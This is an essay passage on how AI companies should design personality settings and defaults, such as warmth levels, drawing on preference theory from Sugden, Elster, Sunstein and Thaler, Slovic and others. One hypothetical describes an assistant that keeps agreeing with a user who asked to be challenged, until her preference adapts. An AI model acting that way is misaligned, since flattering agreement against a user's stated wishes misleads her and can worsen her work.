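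In a thought experiment about a cafeteria, Joe takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. His double, SuperReasoner, has the same tastes and feelings but perfect information, attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whichever is in front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. If rationality required him to rank the two, he would have to invent a ranking, and the cafeteria could not discover it by studying Joe.

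Infante and colleagues conclude that the search for error-free preferences relies on an imaginary "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. In the warmth example, a user might know exactly how encouraging and how brief Default and More are and still have no overall ranking of the two, so correcting her mistakes would not give her one.

The criticism is weaker against those who claim only that better-informed preferences are a better guide. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. In *'On the Econ within'*, they also acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their main targets, doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers the objection about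 inner agents and four others. A company can correct a user's false belief about what More does without assuming that she has a complete underlying ranking of preferences, but it has to accept that on some questions users will have no preference to find.

### Opportunities, roles and values

Robert Sugden, one of the critics, would stop trying to work out what people really want. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which judges an arrangement by whether each person could agree to it as being to her own advantage. Sugden thinks people can agree on wanting more opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are unstable. On this view, the company should let the user who likes warmth in the evening and briskness in the morning have both,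 ideally with a one-tap control, rather than treat her changing preferences as a mistake it has to resolve.

Judging a menu by the opportunities it offers users gives a company good reason to add levels and make switching easy, but less guidance about defaults. If users can reach the same three levels equally easily whichever one is preselected, their opportunities are the same. Extra options can also do harm, for example by making a menu so long that people give up on it. A company could also profit from users' unstable wants by offering the most tempting setting when they are least able to resist it, which technically adds to their opportunities.

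Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead give up preferences as the standard for AI. They argue that an AI system should meet norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in it should negotiate those norms. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good human assistant might be warm or brisk depending on the employer, but would not hide a serious problem with a report to be pleasant. On this view, users may choose how warm ChatGPT is, but the More setting should never make it less truthful, even if they would happily choose that.

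This approach also changes how to interpret ratings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* discusses the idea that someone who compares two replies is judging which is better of its kind, not reporting a personal preference. A user may rate a gentle reply highly because she thinks assistants should talk to people that way, even if she would like blunter replies herself.

If the company writes the norms for what a good assistant does, users may have less say than they would with a menu. People agree more easily about honesty than about emoji, so norms can rule out some settings but can't determine which of the others a particular user should have. Asking people directly about their values doesn't easily solve this either, since Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities poorly predicted how they rated replies. Role-based norms therefore seem best for limiting the menu,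 with users free to choose within those limits.

### Wanting what is on offer

People whose wants have adjusted to the menu are a problem for all of these views. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. He calls wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it couldn't have them, so its contentment is no reason to keep them out of reach.

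The same process could change whether a user wants her assistant to disagree with her. She asks it to challenge her, but it keeps agreeing, and after a few weeks she decides that arguing with a chatbot would have been tiresome. She would then tell a survey that she is satisfied, and a blind comparison would also suggest that she is if she now picks the agreeable reply.

But people also come to like what they have for good reasons. A user who expected to hate warm replies may find that she asks more questions when the assistant is patient with her. Elster distinguishes such learning from sour grapes partly by what happens when circumstances change. Someone who has learned from experience with both options should keep the new preference when both are available again, whereas someone who rejected an option only because it was out of reach would want it as soon as it became available.

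The company could therefore add a control for disagreement and see what the user does. If she turns it on at once, her earlier indifference probably came from not having it. If she uses it for two weeks and then turns it off, she has probably learned that she doesn't like being challenged. If she ignores it, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have a settled preference or may be so used to not having the control that she no longer thinks it worth trying.

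People also adjust their wants on purpose. Slovic calls this preference management and quotes the Talmud, which defines a rich person as "one who is content with his portion." Elster likewise distinguishes deliberately shaping one's own character from changing without realizing it. If a user decides that tone is too trivial to fuss over and stops noticing it, nothing is wrong with her preferences, because she knows what she gave up and why.

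The effects of a preference matter as well as its origin. A user who gets used to a few more emoji than she wanted has adapted to the menu, but few people would call that a defect. It is more serious if she stops wanting honest criticism and her work gets worse, because she has lost something she has reason to care about. Sen has similarly argued that people living in poverty may learn to expect little, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well they live. This argument requires a view about what is worth wanting, and a company that applies it to its users risks dismissing any preference it disapproves of as an adaptation.

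### What menu designers owe users

Sunstein and Thaler argue that designers can't avoid influencing people. In their cafeteria example, the director has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what customers take. The director therefore can't coherently aim to give customers what they would have chosen "on their own". A settings page has the same problem, because even a menu with no default has to list one option first.

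The designer still doesn't have to decide what is good for users and steer them towards it. A company could shuffle the options, make people choose, or announce a rule for setting defaults and stick to it. The cafeteria director in the example wants only to benefit the customers, but an AI company gains when users stay longer or accept replies that are cheaper to produce, so its users have more reason to ask how it chose the arrangement.

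Disclosure would help answer part of that question. The company could state which level is the default, what each level changes, and whether it chose the default because users liked it or because it kept them chatting. This would help a user who takes the default as advice, because she could judge whether to trust it. It wouldn't help someone who never opens the page with this information or who keeps the default to save effort.

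An explanation can also influence the preference it is meant to inform. Slovic discusses this problem in medicine, drawing on the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If patients form their preferences while a doctor is describing the treatments, the doctor can't just supply facts and leave the decision to them, because the description helps produce the decision. MacLean recommends a longer conversation in which the doctor is aware of this influence and avoids dominating the patient. Researchers who ask the public to value the environment face the same problem, and Slovic quotes a proposal that they should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

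For a warmth menu, this suggests showing users more than a sentence about each level. The assistant could answer a user's own message twice, giving the same advice at two levels of warmth, and let her explain why she prefers one. She might realize that she wants warmth for personal writing but not for work. A preference reached this way is still constructed, but because she can explain it, it is better evidence of her values than a click on a label.

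Easy reversal matters most on Sugden's view, and it protects people against mistakes even when the company can't identify them. In the earlier example of users with evenly spread ideals, removing the effort of switching would halve the number who stay on Default. But a user has to know that the control exists and remember to use it, and many of the people Allcott and colleagues paid to try Bing never got round to switching back. Some consequences are also irreversible. For example, a user may not be able to take back chats that a default setting allowed the company to use for training.

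A company could look for a default that users endorse after using it for a while. This approach comes closest to making people better off by their own judgment, and it works even for people who never change the settings. However, using the default may be what led them to endorse it.

Suppose a company gives half its new users Default and the other half More. After a month, 75% of the first group say they are glad they started on Default, and 80% of the second say the same of More, so this test supports both defaults. The company could then swap the two groups' settings for another month and have everyone choose. If about 65% of each group choose More, its support doesn't depend on where people began. If 35% of those who began on Default choose More, compared with 70% of those who began on More, the starting setting is still affecting what people choose.

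In the second case, users' endorsement gives the company no good reason to favor either default. Making everyone choose would at least involve the users, though they would still choose from the company's labels. If the company preselects More anyway, its own interests may be the deciding factor, so it should tell users what it stands to gain.
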